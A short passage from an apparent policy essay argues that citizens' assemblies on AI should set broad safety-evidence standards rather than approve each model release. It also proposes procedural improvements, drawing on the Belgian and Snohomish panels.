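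The other reason not to have assemblies decide on individual releases is that they are slow. Snohomish took almost a year to get from the first news reports to a set of recommendations, while AI companies release new models every few months. An assembly that had to approve each one would either delay them all or become a formality. It could instead set a standard for many models, such as how strong the evidence of safety must be before a company sells a system that gives medical advice.

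A legislature serious about public participation could commission the assembly before drafting its law, let members call their own witnesses, and answer each recommendation in writing within six months. Belgium's panel came after drafting had begun, and Snohomish's members could not question the staff whose work they were regulating. Fixing either problem would not have required anyone to give up the final say.
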